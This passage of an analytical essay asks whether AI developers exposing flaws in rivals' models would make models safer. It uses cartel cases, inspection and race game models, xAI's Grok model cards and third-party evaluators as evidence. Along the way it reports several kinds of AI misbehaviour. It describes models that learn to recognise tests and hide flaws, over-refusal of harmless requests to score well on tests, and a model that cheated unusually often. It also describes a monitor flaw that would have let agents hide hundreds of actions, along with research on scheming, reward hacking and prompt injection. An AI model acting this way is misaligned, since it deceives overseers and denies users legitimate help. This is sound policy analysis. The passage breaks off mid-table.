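The first case concerned nitrogen oxides, which are harmful gases in diesel exhaust. A car can remove much of them by injecting a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust. Using more AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but it requires a larger tank or more frequent refills. The European Commission's *Streszczenie decyzji Komisji* (2021), a summary of its decision, describes a meeting on 25 June 2009 at which Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group agreed on small tanks that would last 10,000 km, which for most carmakers meant 8 to 10 litres. They also exchanged details of their models and signalled to each other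 that they wouldn't try to clean the exhaust better than the law required.

The coordination ended on 1 October 2014, when the companies concluded that they couldn't agree on a uniform tank. They never introduced one, and their actual tanks remained much larger than the size they had discussed, as BMW Group's *Antitrust investigation against automotive manufacturers* stresses. In *EU fines German car makers $1 billion over emission collusion* (McHugh and Cassert, 2021), Volkswagen said that the tanks were two to three times as big, so customers had suffered no harm. The Commission still fined the companies because it treated the conduct as an infringement "by object", which means that it was unlawful by its nature, whatever its effect on the market.

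Daimler revealed the cartel and received full immunity, which spared it a fine of about €727 million, according to EACCNY's *Antitrust*, a copy of the Commission's announcement. The Commission fined Volkswagen about €502 million, after a 45% reduction for helping with the evidence, and BMW about €373 million. The Commission also reduced all the fines by 20% because it had never before prohibited a cartel solely for restricting technical development. The case was separate from Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests, and the Commission found no sign that the three companies had coordinated that cheating.

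A later case is closer to mutual silence, because it concerned what companies told their customers. In April 2025, Britain's competition authority, the CMA, announced that carmakers had agreed not to advertise that a car was more recyclable than the 85% the law required. Most of them had taken part from 2002 to 2017. According to the CMA's *Car industry settles competition law case*, they wanted to "avoid a competitive race". When a company broke the agreement, others complained, and two trade associations intervened in disputes. The fines of about £78 million also covered a second agreement not to pay for the recycling of old cars.

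The European Commission fined 15 carmakers and a trade association about €458 million over the same practices. According to Auto Recycling World's *Commission fines car manufacturers and association €458 million*, it found that the companies had wanted to stop buyers from considering recycling when they chose a car. If buyers had considered recycling, each company would have faced more pressure to improve.

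Advertisements are public and carry their maker's name, which helps explain how so many companies kept this up for 15 years. Members could easily see who had broken the agreement, and the trade associations could clear up misunderstandings. In the formula, a was close to 1 and e was probably low. A developer that secretly pays for a report on a rival's model is much harder to catch.

Daimler, which had become Mercedes-Benz by the time of the later fines, confessed in both cases. The confessions brought it large rewards, but it reported the emissions cartel in December 2015, 14 months after that cartel ended, and the recycling cartel in September 2019, two years after the Commission says that one ended. Immunity seems to be better at revealing old agreements than at breaking current ones. It also gives little protection against customers who sue for damages, as Wolters Kluwer's *Uncharted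 legal territory* points out. And it can't work on developers that are silent without an agreement, because they have nothing to confess.

### When silence becomes an illegal agreement

A developer that keeps quiet because it fears retaliation has made its own decision, and competition law generally allows companies to anticipate what their rivals will do. European law prohibits agreements and "concerted practices", a term for coordination that falls short of an agreement. The outcome for the public can be the same whether companies keep quiet independently or coordinate, but companies that coordinate have communicated with each other and so removed their uncertainty about what their rivals will do.

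An investigator would therefore learn little from silence alone. Silence is more suspicious between two close rivals that could both profit from exposing each other than among five developers that could not, but the threat of retaliation could also explain it. A brief exchange of attacks wouldn't rule out collusion either. Green and Porter show that occasional price wars can be part of a working cartel, so two developers that expose each other for a few months and then stop may have returned to an agreement.

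Records of contact are much better evidence. In the recycling case, the CMA had emails, minutes and a written charter, and it knew that companies had complained when others broke the rules. Renault had even asked its competitors for an exemption from the ban on advertising recycled materials, which it wouldn't have needed if it had chosen that policy alone. If someone at a developer wrote in an internal memo, "if we publish this, they will come after us," that would point towards independent restraint, whereas a message offering to hold back a report if the rival did the same would point towards a pact.

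Green and Porter also think that companies following a rule as complicated as the one they describe would probably have had to discuss it. Discussion helps companies stay silent about each other, because they can deny false rumours and ask who funded a report. If regular calls raised a from 0.5 to 0.9 and cut e from 0.2 to 0.05, the threshold would fall from 0.91 to 0.56. Musk's proposed calls every few weeks could have this effect even if the developers joined them only to discuss safety.

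Developers can work together on safety without agreeing to be silent. The European Commission's letter in the emissions case, *Case AT.40178* (2021), lists joint work by the carmakers that its competition department saw no reason to act against. They could standardise the tank's filler opening, because this didn't appear to make the exhaust cleaning worse. They could set minimum quality requirements for parts, since each company was free to demand more. They could also share data for planning the AdBlue supply, as long as they anonymised and combined it.

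Judging by how the Commission treated carmakers, developers could probably agree on a minimum set of safety tests if each remained free to run harder ones and publish what it found. A promise to give a rival two weeks to fix a flaw before publication has an obvious safety purpose. A promise never to publish would be harder to defend, especially if it covered flaws that the tester could have found as an ordinary customer. The riskiest clause would make one company's silence depend on the other's. No court or regulator seems to have ruled on such a clause between AI developers, so this is a guess.

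Chris Lehane of OpenAI said in September 2026 that his company, Anthropic and Google DeepMind didn't need an antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). US senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff had nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to extract their data. A source said the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill, though any AI proposal looked unlikely to pass that year.

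Such an exemption would make it legally safer for a developer to warn a rival about a dangerous flaw, which could get the flaw fixed sooner. But the law would need to distinguish sharing findings with a rival from agreeing with that rival to keep them secret. Otherwise, developers could exchange their worst findings privately and use the exemption to defend a pact not to publish them.

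## Would exposure by rivals make models safer?

If developers started exposing flaws in each other's models, the public would learn more about the models it uses. The models would not necessarily improve, because a developer that fears exposure can fix a flaw, hide it better, or leave it and risk exposure.

In the hopeful case, exposure starts a race to the top, where each developer raises its safety standard because its rivals raise theirs. Suppose developer A is about to launch a model that will reveal a business's passwords to any customer who asks persistently enough. Fixing this would delay the launch, and few buyers would notice the difference. But if a rival, B, is likely to find the flaw and publish it, A has a reason to fix it first. A can then publish the same flaw in B's model without worrying that B will do the same to A. B then has to fix its model too. Buyers start to expect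 models to protect passwords, and the next developer to launch without the fix looks careless.

### How often would a developer fix a flaw?

This works only while B keeps testing, and B has little reason to test a model that A has probably fixed. Game theorists call this an inspection game. They began studying it in the 1960s to work out how often to inspect a country that might be breaking an arms-control treaty.

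In the same two-developer example, again with illustrative numbers, A's new model has a flaw that A can fix for 12. If A leaves the flaw and B finds it, A loses 60. Testing costs B 5, and B gains 35 from publishing a flaw (the diversion of 45 minus the spillover of 10). A decides whether to fix the flaw, and B decides whether to test, without knowing what the other has done.

| | B tests | B doesn't test |
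|---|---|---|
| A fixes the flaw | A loses 12, B loses 5 | A loses 12, B gets 0 |
| A leaves the flaw | A loses 60, B gains 30 | A loses 0, B gets 0 |

In every cell of this table, one of the two would rather have done something else. If A fixes the flaw, B saves money by not testing. If B doesn't test, A saves money by leaving the flaw, and then B would gain by testing. The only Nash equilibrium is one in which neither can predict the other. Let f be the chance that A leaves the flaw, and t the chance that B tests. B will mix testing with not testing only if a test brings in what it costs on average, and A will mix only if leaving the flaw costs as much on average as fixing it:

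35f = 5, so f = 1/7

60t = 12, so t = 1/5

The flaw therefore remains in one release in seven, and B tests one release in five. If nobody tested and A cared only about profit, the flaw would remain in every release, so the threat of exposure greatly reduces the number of flawed releases. Very little of this benefit would be visible. B would publish a flaw in only about 3% of releases (1/7 × 1/5), and about another 11% would reach the public with a flaw that nobody outside A knew about. So a shortage of published flaws wouldn't show that the threat was failing.

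The flaw rate can't settle at zero, because B earns money only from the flaws it finds. If the rate falls below one in seven, B loses money by testing, so it stops testing.

In this game, fining A for published flaws leaves its flaw rate unchanged and makes B test less often. Suppose the government charges A another 60 for a published flaw and keeps the money. A now stands to lose 120, so a one in ten chance of a test is enough to make leaving the flaw as costly as fixing it. B's costs and gains haven't changed, so the flaw rate that makes a test worthwhile is still one in seven. B therefore tests half as often, and the share of releases with an undiscovered flaw rises slightly, from 11.4% to 12.9%. George Tsebelis made the same point about police and speeding drivers in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis* (1989).

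This result depends on B adjusting its testing to the fine, which a real company might not do so precisely. If B always tested 15% of releases, A would fix the flaw if it faced the fine and leave it otherwise. If B received the fine as a bounty, the flaw rate would fall to about 5%.

Cheaper testing reduces flaws. If a test cost 2.5 instead of 5, B would find it worthwhile to test even when flaws were rarer, and the flaw rate would halve to one in 14. Petri and the other open testing tools could lower the cost of testing. Making the flaw cheaper to fix would reduce testing but leave the flaw rate unchanged. An unreliable test would raise the flaw rate somewhat. If B's test caught only 80% of flaws, 18% of releases would have the flaw, and B would have to test a quarter of releases to keep A indifferent between fixing the flaw and leaving it in.

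The number of rivals makes a much larger difference.

| Number of developers | Gain from publishing, before the cost of testing | Releases in which the flaw remains |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 35 | 14% |
| 3 | 12.5 | 45% |
| 4 | 5 | 100% |
| 5 | 1.25 | 100% |

With three developers, each of A's rivals hopes the other will pay for the test, so A is more likely to get away with leaving a flaw unfixed. With five, a rival would gain only 1.25 from exposing the flaw, so it wouldn't pay 5 for a test even if it were certain that the flaw was there. A knows that nobody will test, so fear of exposure doesn't lead it to fix anything. Even if a test cost only 1, a rival would want to be at least 80% sure of finding a flaw before testing.

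### Fixing what rivals can measure

The game has only one flaw, while a real developer has to choose which of many to fix, and a rival with an ordinary account can see only some of them. A developer that moved engineers from supervising its internal agents to blocking jailbreaks would improve its published record, but might make an incident like the Hugging Face break-in more likely.

A developer can also make a flaw harder to find instead of fixing it. Suppose a real fix costs A 12, but hiding the flaw from B's test costs only 3, for example by training the model on the kind of prompts B uses. A will then never fix the flaw. B will test one release in twenty and find the flaw in one in seven of those it tests, the same rate as in the original game, but now every release will have the flaw. A developer could also hide a flaw unintentionally. If it trains against its rivals' published tests,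 it could produce a model that recognises tests, which Kovařík and colleagues worried about, while believing that it had fixed the flaw.

Other industries have had similar trouble with public grades. In January 1998, Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display hygiene grades in their windows. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) found that inspection scores rose and diners became more sensitive to hygiene. It also estimated that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by 20%, partly because restaurants got cleaner, since diners switching to cleaner restaurants couldn't explain the whole drop. For years this was the standard example of publicity making a product safer.

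*New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader, 2019) then re-examined the illness figures with better data. The largest salmonella outbreak in California's history had hit the south of the state before the grades appeared. As the outbreak passed, illness also fell in neighbouring counties that hadn't changed their grading. The restaurants' scores did improve, but it is doubtful whether fewer people fell ill as a result.

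Publishing death rates for heart surgery seems to have done some harm. New York and Pennsylvania did this for bypass operations in the early 1990s, adjusting the rates for how ill the patients were. A surgeon can often tell that a patient is riskier than the adjustment allows for, and can improve his record by not operating. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in these states with those elsewhere. After the rates were published, patients were better matched to hospitals, but doctors and hospitals also became choosier about whom they treated. Overall, costs rose and health got worse, particularly among the sickest, at least in the short run.

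The AI equivalent of turning away a sick patient is refusing a request that only looks dangerous. In the 2025 exercise, the Claude models made few false statements partly because they declined to answer so many questions. A developer that expects rivals to test for help with biological weapons could score well by refusing most questions about viruses, including those of doctors tracking an outbreak. Musk's company, which became SpaceXAI when SpaceX acquired xAI in 2026, has said it considers such refusals as serious a risk as helping malicious users. SpaceXAI has a commercial interest in saying so, but the surgeons' record suggests the problem is real. Rivals could reduce it by publishing each other's refusals of harmless requests alongside the harmful answers.

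Restaurants and surgeons also faced official graders who assessed all of them, whereas a rival would choose which developer to test and how. That gives developers even more reason to concentrate on whatever the rival is likely to measure.

### When knowing more makes a race more dangerous

Competitors also learn from test results how capable a model is. Two of the checks Musk wants, which test whether a model will help with biological and nuclear weapons, partly measure what the model knows. A competitor that ran them on a rival's model a week or two before its launch would learn how far ahead or behind that rival was.

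Exposure by rivals could make developers less careful, according to a model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In the model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

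A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI works, 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster. Here e is "enmity", or how much a team minds losing. At e = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 losing is as bad as a disaster. Talent mostly decides the race when μ is large, but a team can easily win by cutting precautions when μ is small.

Suppose every team knows every capability, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to s − Δ to catch up. Winning that way is worth s − Δ to it, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The leader can be just careful enough that the second team doesn't bother:

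s − Δ = (1 − e)s, so s = Δ/e

If the leader's lead (Δ) is larger than the enmity between the teams (e), the leader can choose complete safety. With enmity of 1, a leader that is 0.5 ahead runs a 50% risk of disaster, and one that is only 0.1 ahead runs a 90% risk. The leader therefore becomes careless when it learns that the race is close.

Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know only their own capability, and for teams that don't know even that. Putting numbers into their formulas for two teams gives these risks of disaster:

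| | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| High enmity (e = 1), talent matters more (μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Lower enmity (e = 0.5), talent matters less (μ = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Developers know a good deal about their own models, so exposure would mostly move them from the middle column to the last. This raises the risk in the first row and lowers it in the second. Armstrong and colleagues note the second result themselves, although their model is usually remembered for the first. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains the conflict by separating two effects of revealing capabilities. Rivals compete less if they turn out to be far apart, but cut corners if they turn out to be close.

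This seems a fairly weak objection to exposure. Developers already publish their best scores on public tests, and a list of successful jailbreaks is little evidence of who is ahead. The objection is stronger for early access and tests of dangerous abilities. The hostility that exposure creates may matter more. If both teams know both capabilities and μ is 1, raising enmity from 0.5 to 1 raises the risk of disaster from 42% to 67%. A developer publicly humiliated by a rival might well mind losing to it more. Sharing the prize has the opposite effect. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) shows this by adding to the same model a promise to give away part of any enormous profits.

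In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams calculate perfectly and choose once. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues instead modelled a population of companies that copy whichever strategy has been doing well. Suppose careless development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development and precautions cost nothing. Two companies are better off both being safe than both being careless if carelessness carries more than a 33% risk of disaster. But a company that thinks its rival is equally likely to be safe or careless should choose safety only if the risk is above 78%. When the risk is between 33% and 78%, companies tend to become careless, which leaves them all worse off.

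Exposure can help in this model if it has consequences. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) adds inspectors who sometimes catch a careless company and slow it down. If carelessness carries a 50% risk of disaster and a company that gets caught has to stop altogether, safety becomes the better choice once the chance of getting caught exceeds one in three. But a rival that publishes a flaw can only take customers away from the company, unless a court or regulator acts on what the rival published.

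### People in a laboratory race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had people play a similar race online for money. Their main analysis covers 338 participants, each playing a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won a prize, but a player who won or tied could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback rose with how often that player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

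Both of the researchers' main preregistered predictions failed. Participants played Unsafe about equally often whether the limit was 60% or 90%, and a separate measure of their appetite for risk didn't predict their choices. The clearest pattern the researchers found afterwards was that people tended to play Unsafe after their opponent had done so. When someone had just played Safe in a level race, their odds of playing Unsafe next were about 80% higher if their opponent had just played Unsafe.

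The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. People who had just played Safe played Unsafe more often when they were behind, but in the fullest analyses this was statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for each person's first move. Fernández Domingos and Han describe these patterns as associations, not causes, because they found them after the planned tests had failed and because each move depends on everything before it.

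The experiment is relevant because participants could always see how careless their opponent had been. If developers respond as these people did, publishing proof that a competitor skips its safety tests might persuade others to skip theirs. But nobody in the experiment lost customers for playing Unsafe, so all a player could learn from an opponent's careless move was that they were falling behind. And because every pair had full information, the experiment can't show whether people would have behaved better or worse without it. A version would be much more informative about exposure if half the pairs couldn't see each other's choices and some players were penalized when theirs became public.

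### What xAI did after its rivals' researchers complained

The nearest real case began on 9 July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without a system card. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes how Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of reporting "reckless". Marks wondered what tests xAI had run and whether it had run them properly. Researchers at OpenAI complained too. *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk's "Reckless" and "Completely Irresponsible" Grok Scandal* (Al-Sibai) quotes one critic, who worked for a competitor and had hesitated to comment, as saying "it's not about competition".

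The researchers spoke as individuals and mostly objected to missing tests, though Marks also cited examples of Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Dan Hendrycks, who advised xAI on safety, replied that the company had tested for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results. According to Nolan, xAI and other developers had promised in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about their models' risks.

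Six weeks after the release, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (20 August 2025), which reports that the model answered almost none of the harmful requests in xAI's own test, even under jailbreaks. With its safeguards removed, it scored at least 60% on a test of practical virology, on which human experts score 22%. It was dishonest 43% of the time on MASK, a set of 1,000 questions that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs when pressured to lie.

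xAI's safety framework allowed a dishonesty rate of up to 50% on that test, so Grok 4 passed. The blog post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls such thresholds "near-meaningless". It does note that xAI seems to have added instructions against misuse to the model's system message in late August, which would be a change to the product as well as to the paperwork.

Microsoft, which sells access to Grok 4 through its cloud service, ran its own tests of the model. Its undated product page, *Grok 4*, warns that the model was less aligned than the others Microsoft had evaluated and sold in the same way, and carried a higher risk of harmful content. Microsoft could be frank with little risk to its revenue because customers who leave Grok for another model on the same service are still Microsoft's customers. It therefore keeps most of the business Grok loses, without having to win anyone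 over from a competitor.

xAI kept publishing after August. It produced the *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) in September, the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) in November and the *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) the following April. It then launched Grok 4.5, which Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 8 July 2026, and Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, noticed that a card was missing again. This time the company dated its card 14 July. For Grok 4.6, the card has the same date as the model's European release in SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026).

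| Model | Release | Date on the card | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 42 days |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 | 6 days |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 | None |

The newer cards are longer, though safety isn't their main subject. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) gives its primary purpose as describing the model's capabilities, and the safety results come after long sections on coding and office work. It reports a dishonesty rate of 0.67% on a version of MASK. This can't be compared with the earlier 43%, because SpaceXAI changed the grading so that answers in which the model was obviously playing a role no longer counted as lies, which may be a fairer way to grade.

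The same card reports a bias rate of 20.4% on contentious questions. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) has no section for that test, but it adds two on biological risk. SpaceXAI corrected several of the card's safety results five days after its original date. So by the second half of 2026, the company was publishing safety results for its main models close to release, but it chose which tests to keep from one model to the next.

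SpaceXAI had also begun to grade its rivals. On its test of whether a coding agent truthfully reports what it has done, its own Grok 4.5 scored 84%, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scored 59% and the Chinese model GLM 5.2 scored 38%. The test is internal, so outsiders can't easily check the results.

It is much harder to show that the criticism caused any of this. The timing of the first card is consistent with that explanation, since according to Nolan xAI had also released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests. But an earlier Grok had praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler" the week before the researchers' complaints appeared in the press, which gave xAI's customers a more alarming reason to ask about safety. New European Union duties for makers of general-purpose models also took effect on 2 August 2025, 18 days before the date on the card, and the card mentions customers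 in the EU. Or xAI might just have been late, since Google and OpenAI had both released models that year before their safety reports were ready.

California's transparency law is a better explanation for the later cards. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), last updated two days before the law took effect, says that it complies with the law. The law can't explain the August 2025 card, because the state had not yet passed it, but it gave xAI a reason to keep publishing cards once the complaints had faded.

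The researchers probably helped to get the first card published, or published sooner, but the evidence comes from only one company, during a scandal and a change in the law. The evidence that Grok became safer is even weaker. The best of it is a possible change to Grok's instructions in August 2025, and the scores that might settle the question come from tests that xAI chose, ran and later altered.

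## Can third-party evaluators do the exposing?

SpaceXAI chose the tests on which its newer models look safer, but a third-party evaluator could choose different ones. Readers have less reason to distrust an evaluator because it has no competing model to sell. It also doesn't lose customers when one bad report makes people wary of every model. But someone has to pay for the testing, and the most informative tests need the developer's permission. How honest an evaluator can be therefore depends largely on where the money and permission come from.

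| Who pays the evaluator | What it can test | Who controls publication | Likely bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer it tests | Unreleased models, training records and staff, as far as the contract allows | The evaluator, within the developer's right to redact | Towards leniency |
| A rival of that developer | Released models | Often the rival, which can shelve a disappointing report | Towards accusation, and towards flaws that make customers switch |
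| Neither | Released models, unless the developer volunteers more | The evaluator | Towards whatever its funders care about |

### When the developer pays

Suppose, for illustration, that a developer pays an evaluator 8 per release for tests that cost the evaluator 5, for a profit of 3. If the evaluator values each round at 0.9 times the one before, its later contracts are worth 3 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 27. Publicly reporting a serious flaw could cost it all 27 if the developer then hires someone else. Having several clients helps, though the others may also hesitate to hire a firm that has just embarrassed one of them.

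Evaluators that work unpaid can still depend on developers. METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, but OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access and free use of their models. A developer can withdraw both. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost".

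METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, were unusually frank about this after they investigated the Hugging Face break-in. They had planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits, and received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit. OpenAI redacted non-public information from their report. They also changed its structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. Even without a threat from OpenAI, they worried about discouraging developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents, and they admitted that this worry affected how they drafted, edited and redacted the report.

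Still, evaluators don't always go easy on developers that give them access. METR lists its June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol as a partnership with OpenAI, yet it reported that the model cheated unusually often. An evaluator that never embarrassed anyone would also struggle to persuade readers that its approval meant much.

### The argument over publication

In September 2026, Amodei said outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. On 13 October, Reuters reported that both companies had been seeking strict control over publication as recently as 5 October. Its two sources said the companies feared embedded staff would take trade secrets to rivals.

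Anthropic replied that this didn't describe all of its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to comment on and approve new evaluators' reports while the two sides got to know each other. A new evaluator would therefore need Anthropic's approval when it had the most reason to please the company. OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports. It redacts confidential information, and evaluators can disclose that it has made major redactions.

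A trade secret can also be evidence of danger. For example, the way a developer rewards its model during training is commercially valuable, and it may also explain why the model cheats. A contract that Reuters saw can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent, so what they can expose depends heavily on what the developer may call confidential.

One proposed protection would bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. This would make leaks less likely, but it would also make the evaluator more dependent on a single client. The evaluator would also lose the chance to compare two developers' practices from the inside, which no rival or customer can do.

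Anthropic chose Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator before settling the details of Faculty's access and reporting. Anthropic is paying Faculty and has said that this is "not how it should work", according to the URL of an earlier article linked in Stan (2026), *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. (Stan also gets the contract clause backwards, writing that it allows evaluators to publish confidential details without consent.) It isn't clear whether Faculty counts as a new evaluator whose reports Anthropic can approve.

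An earlier pilot shows that evaluators can help a developer fix flaws while telling the public very little. Between 21 July and 11 August, METR and Redwood each had one researcher examine OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes several vulnerabilities they found, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitor. OpenAI received a 61-page report and said it had patched the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, though the evaluators hadn't checked the fixes. The public got a broad summary on 22 October, ten weeks after the work ended. OpenAI could redact that summary, and the evaluators couldn't independently disclose the redacted material.

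### What OpenAI's four evaluators may see

OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 give evaluators more freedom to publish than that pilot did. They also differ a great deal from one another.

| Evaluator | What it will study | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developer, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six researchers for four months, on agreed questions, models and periods |
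| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One training run at first; the scope of a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, was unsettled |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests after training are good enough | Six weeks; no public results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will publish some |

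Apollo has the most detailed published terms. It can examine relevant code, training data, records of training runs and intermediate versions of models. OpenAI may withhold material for technical, security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because it is unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may interview, though Apollo can propose names, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

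Apollo will publish two reports with its own conclusions, but OpenAI can ask it to leave out confidential evidence for them. Apollo may then explain how the omission affects its findings. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms come from Apollo's announcement, which thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

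So OpenAI can't veto an unwelcome conclusion, but it may be able to keep readers from checking it. If Apollo reported that training had rewarded deception but had to leave out the training records, readers would have to decide whether to believe Apollo or OpenAI. They would have more reason to trust Apollo than a competitor, and a visible redaction would count against OpenAI. But the finding would probably sway fewer customers than a jailbreak that anyone can repeat.

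Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. It also points out that METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR proposed in October, which would ideally have given evaluators the same kind of access to code and infrastructure as an employee. Thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but says the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised in September. None of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, though such checks were a central purpose of Amodei's scheme.

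Goodfire is the least likely of the four to expose anything. Its work could well make OpenAI's models safer, but ITPro reports that OpenAI's own researchers are the work's "primary audience", and thezvi compares the arrangement to contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

### Employees who talk to evaluators

Evaluators depend on employees to tell them where to look. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information, in a case involving work with an outside evaluation organisation (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*). The Wall Street Journal reported an allegation that they had shared confidential information with the organisation, which nobody named publicly (cited in Yeni Şafak, *OpenAI dismisses 3 researchers over alleged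 data mishandling*).

The researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, denied wrongdoing in an open letter, which linked two of the dismissals to contact with people outside OpenAI. Korbak had talked to evaluators to build trust during the Hugging Face investigation and believed that OpenAI's rules allowed it. Balesni had consulted outsiders about keeping models' reasoning readable, and the letter said that he had removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Wang said that OpenAI had dismissed her for accessing an executive's email, and that she had opened it by mistake and reported it at once.

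OpenAI said on 9 October that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's statement that the breach went "beyond what's outlined in the letter". OpenAI didn't say what else it had found, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers also said that former colleagues were now afraid to work with outside experts as they used to. If that is true, an evaluator with all the access in its contract could still learn less than METR did in August.

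### When a rival pays

A rival that hires an evaluator faces the same calculation as one that publishes in its own name. In the original example, with five developers, it would lose money, so it wouldn't commission the report. An evaluator may make the accusation more credible, but the other three developers would still take most of the diverted customers.

A developer is unlikely to share its training records with an evaluator paid by a competitor. The evaluator would have to use an ordinary account or downloaded weights, and would miss much of what Apollo or METR can see. One advantage is that it would have no privileged access to lose.

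The bias would come mostly from the rival's control over which work gets done. It could commission five reports, publish the one that found a flaw and drop the rest, even if each evaluator was scrupulously honest. This is the selective reporting that cut the chance of a true accusation from 63% to 39% in the earlier example. A better contract would announce the test in advance, apply it to the sponsor's own model too, and require publication whatever the result. Few developers would pay for that unless they were fairly confident that their own model would do well. (Covert sponsorship would leave readers unable to check any of these terms.)

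The nearest thing to a working example is Apollo's help with OpenAI's scheming tests in 2025, but Anthropic had agreed to that exercise.

### When neither developer pays

An evaluator with a steady outside income can keep testing after developers have started to behave well, which a profit-seeking rival can't. In the earlier inspection game, it could get developers to fix the flaw by testing slightly more than a fifth of releases, chosen at random. At 5 per test, that costs a little over 1 per release, and it works as well with five developers as with two.

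The evaluator would then find almost nothing, and its funders would have to recognize this as success. A foundation that judged it by how many scandals it uncovered might cut its budget, and the flaws would come back. The result applies only to flaws that an outsider can find.

In 2025, METR tested DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and later DeepSeek and Qwen models without their makers' involvement. All of these are Chinese models with downloadable weights. Over the same period, METR tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with those companies, so the developers with the most capable models mostly had some say in the terms.

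Gray Swan (2026), a security company founded by Carnegie Mellon researchers, went further on 1 December with its Frontier Hazard Tracker, which ranks named models on 17 benchmarks. Outsiders can already use these models, so Gray Swan doesn't need an invitation from their makers to test them. It builds tests from automatically generated attacks and from attacks that work in its public contests, which have attracted more than 23,000 red-teamers. It publishes the results for anyone to examine and reuse.

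One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. Another measures indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document that the model reads. The table gives some of the main results from TechCrunch's report, as relayed by UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*.

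| Test | Model | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
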